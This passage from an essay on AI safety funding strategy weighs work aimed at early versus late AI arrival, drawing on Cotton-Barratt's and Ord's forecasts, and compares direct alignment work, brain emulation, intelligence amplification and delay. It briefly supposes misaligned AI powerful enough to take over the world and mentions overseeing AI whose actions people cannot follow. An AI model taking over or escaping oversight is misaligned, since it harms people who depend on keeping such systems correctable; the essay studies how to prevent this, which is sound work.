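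Write $p$ for the probability of each case, $n$ for how relevant today's work would be to it, and $r$ for the total work people will have done by the time they need a solution. The value of work aimed at early AI, compared with work aimed at late AI, is

$$\frac{v_{\text{early}}}{v_{\text{late}}} = \frac{p_{\text{early}}}{p_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{n_{\text{early}}}{n_{\text{late}}} \times \frac{r_{\text{late}}}{r_{\text{early}}} = 0.22 \times 1.5 \times 10 = 3.3.$$

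The numbers are median guesses from a few researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute. They thought early AI was less than a quarter as likely as late AI, yet work aimed at early AI came out about three times as valuable. Cotton-Barratt then assumed that work attracts more work, so that a field 1% larger today stays 1% larger. Under that assumption, work aimed at late AI was about one and a half times as valuable as work aimed at early AI. He concluded that work for late AI should mainly aim to bring in more people, and that early AI might be getting too little attention.

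His early period ends in 2035. Metaculus' central date for general AI is now 2032, so early AI has become more likely than late AI, which would shift both answers towards the early case. But many more people now work on problems that would matter if AI came soon, so the tenfold difference in total work has probably shrunk.

In March 2026, Ord argued in *Broad Timelines* that expert disagreement is itself a reason for a very wide forecast. His median for AI powerful enough to take over the world if it were misaligned was 2038, with an 80% range of 3 to 100 years. He put the chance of it arriving within five years at one in five, so a project that needs five years to produce results, such as writing a book, loses only a fifth of its value. He guessed that if someone's best option takes five to ten years to produce results, it would remain the best about half the time once they allowed for AI.

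Ord still wants governments and academics to do more to prepare for early AI, because the world would be least ready for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk have moved from hedging against short timelines to betting on them. He told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that work for short timelines has special advantages because it is more concrete and more neglected, but that a balanced portfolio makes sense when the date is uncertain.

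Under Ord's forecast, Schons's emulation of a fly or a fish by about 2034 would keep between half and four fifths of its value, and a human emulation in the 2070s would keep between a tenth and half. But Ord wrote before METR's report on Anthropic. If Paul Christiano's estimate of a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year applied every year, a five-year project would keep only 13% of its value.

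Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) emphasises that the choice depends both on when AI is likely to arrive, which forecasts like these estimate, and on how much a given effort could achieve if it did arrive then. The second question has received much less study. One forum writer combined the two by weighting each period according to how important its decisions would be and how far extra effort could influence them. About 44% of the weight fell before 2029 and only 13% after 2036. On those figures, even a master's degree is a poor investment for somebody who wants to make AI safer, and emulation research would be relevant to only part of the last 13%.

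### Who would spend the effort where

Leike and other alignment researchers at AI companies favour direct work on the models people are building now. This work can help immediately, and it is the only research in this comparison that still helps if superintelligence is two years away. But companies want their products to behave well, so they will pay for some of it whatever anyone else does. By Ord's reasoning about work that would have happened anyway, a charity's money should do more good on problems that companies have less reason to solve soon, such as overseeing AI whose actions people can't follow.

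Supporters of emulation often present it as a hedge. In 2023 the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, held a workshop chaired by Anders Sandberg on which approaches to emulation a coordinated effort could speed up. The hope was to have software minds with human values before unaligned AGI arrived. Carboncopies, a foundation that promotes emulation, recommends it to anyone who wants a hedge over the next decade. It reasons that if AI proves too expensive to scale up, AGI may need insights from the human brain. That is a strange reason for somebody worried about dangerous AI to fund the research, since those insights are what makes $h$ large.

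80,000 Hours lists work on emulation as "sometimes recommended", below its top priorities, and is more confident in research on how to govern emulation than in work to speed it up. A contributor to the discussion of *Digital people could make AI safer* saw the small chance of getting digital people before AI as a reason not to focus on them. The contributor also thought the neuroscience might be useful much earlier, for instance in devices that connect brains to computers.

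Dai preferred intelligence amplification (making people smarter by biological or technical means) to building a friendly AI directly. He proposed using cloning or embryo selection to produce many more people as able as the mathematician John von Neumann, and then having them do the research. He thought that if the effort went wrong, the future would at least be more likely to reflect some human values. Yudkowsky and Soares now take a similar view.

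Embryo selection is slow, because a child selected as an embryo today would start a research career around 2050. In the invented races, the chance that neither kind of AI has arrived after 25 years is 6% if dangerous AI takes 10 years on average, and 22% if it takes 20. Dai accepted this, so his plan included holding back all significant AI work until the children had grown up. Drugs or surgery for adults would be quicker if they worked, but nobody has a method that makes a clever adult much cleverer.

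Smarter people could also build dangerous AI faster, and so could emulated researchers. Muehlhauser considered keeping the technique secret, but thought this would be very hard. He could imagine one exception, a treatment with a 10% risk of cancer, which a few people devoted to friendly AI might accept but most AI researchers would refuse. Shulman had suggested to him that cleverer researchers might rely more on understanding and less on brute computing power, which would favour safety. Muehlhauser agreed, but doubted the effect would be large enough to matter.

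MIRI and the AI Futures Project put delay first. Delay doesn't solve the technical problem, so its value depends on what people do with the time. A ban on training more powerful models would hardly affect the kind of mathematical theory MIRI used to do, but research like Leike's could test only existing models. The ban would help emulation and intelligence amplification most, because both need decades.

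Some work would be useful whichever of these plans succeeds. In the 2011 discussion, one participant suggested writing better textbooks on friendly AI, so that later researchers, whether emulated or biologically enhanced, would be more likely to get it right. *Short Timelines Don’t Devalue Long Horizon Research* extends the idea to AI. If AI agents can take over a research programme within a few years, people can usefully start one they have no hope of finishing themselves. They should focus on stating the problems clearly and working out how to recognise a good answer, since an AI given a vague question may return something that only looks like progress.

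### What better estimates would be worth

Research on the estimates takes the fewest resources of these options, and Cotton-Barratt recommended it because his answer varied so much with the inputs. Choosing the lowest guess for each input makes work on early AI about an eighth as valuable as work on late AI, while choosing the highest makes it about 150 times as valuable. He thought people could narrow this range fairly easily, because few had thought about these numbers and those who had could compare their reasons.

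The invented race gives a rough estimate of how much it is worth to know which forecast is right. Suppose a funder can pay either for a tenth more progress on friendly AI or for emulation to arrive two years sooner, and thinks it would be equally good for either to win. She gives equal odds to two forecasts, one in which dangerous AI has a one in three chance of arriving each year and one in which it takes 20 years on average. Averaged over both forecasts, funding friendly AI would reduce the chance of dangerous AI coming first by 0.55 percentage points, and funding emulation would reduce it by 0.75. If she could find out which forecast was right before choosing, the average reduction would be 0.85 points, which would justify spending up to about an eighth of her budget on finding out.

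Studies could answer some narrow questions, including whether anyone can work out the brain's learning rules before AGI exists, but no study will establish when superintelligence will arrive. The memo estimates that 10,000 measurements would cost about $5 million, using one microscope and one system for growing cells. Researchers could derive learning rules from half of the measurements and check them against the rest. Accurate predictions would greatly weaken the memo's reason for expecting so little from early funding, while poor ones would give funders a good reason not to spend the next $95 million.

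Besides costing $5 million, the experiment carries a risk. A learning rule that worked would be the kind of partial progress that *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* warns against, so before growing the first cells, the laboratory would need to decide who could see the results.
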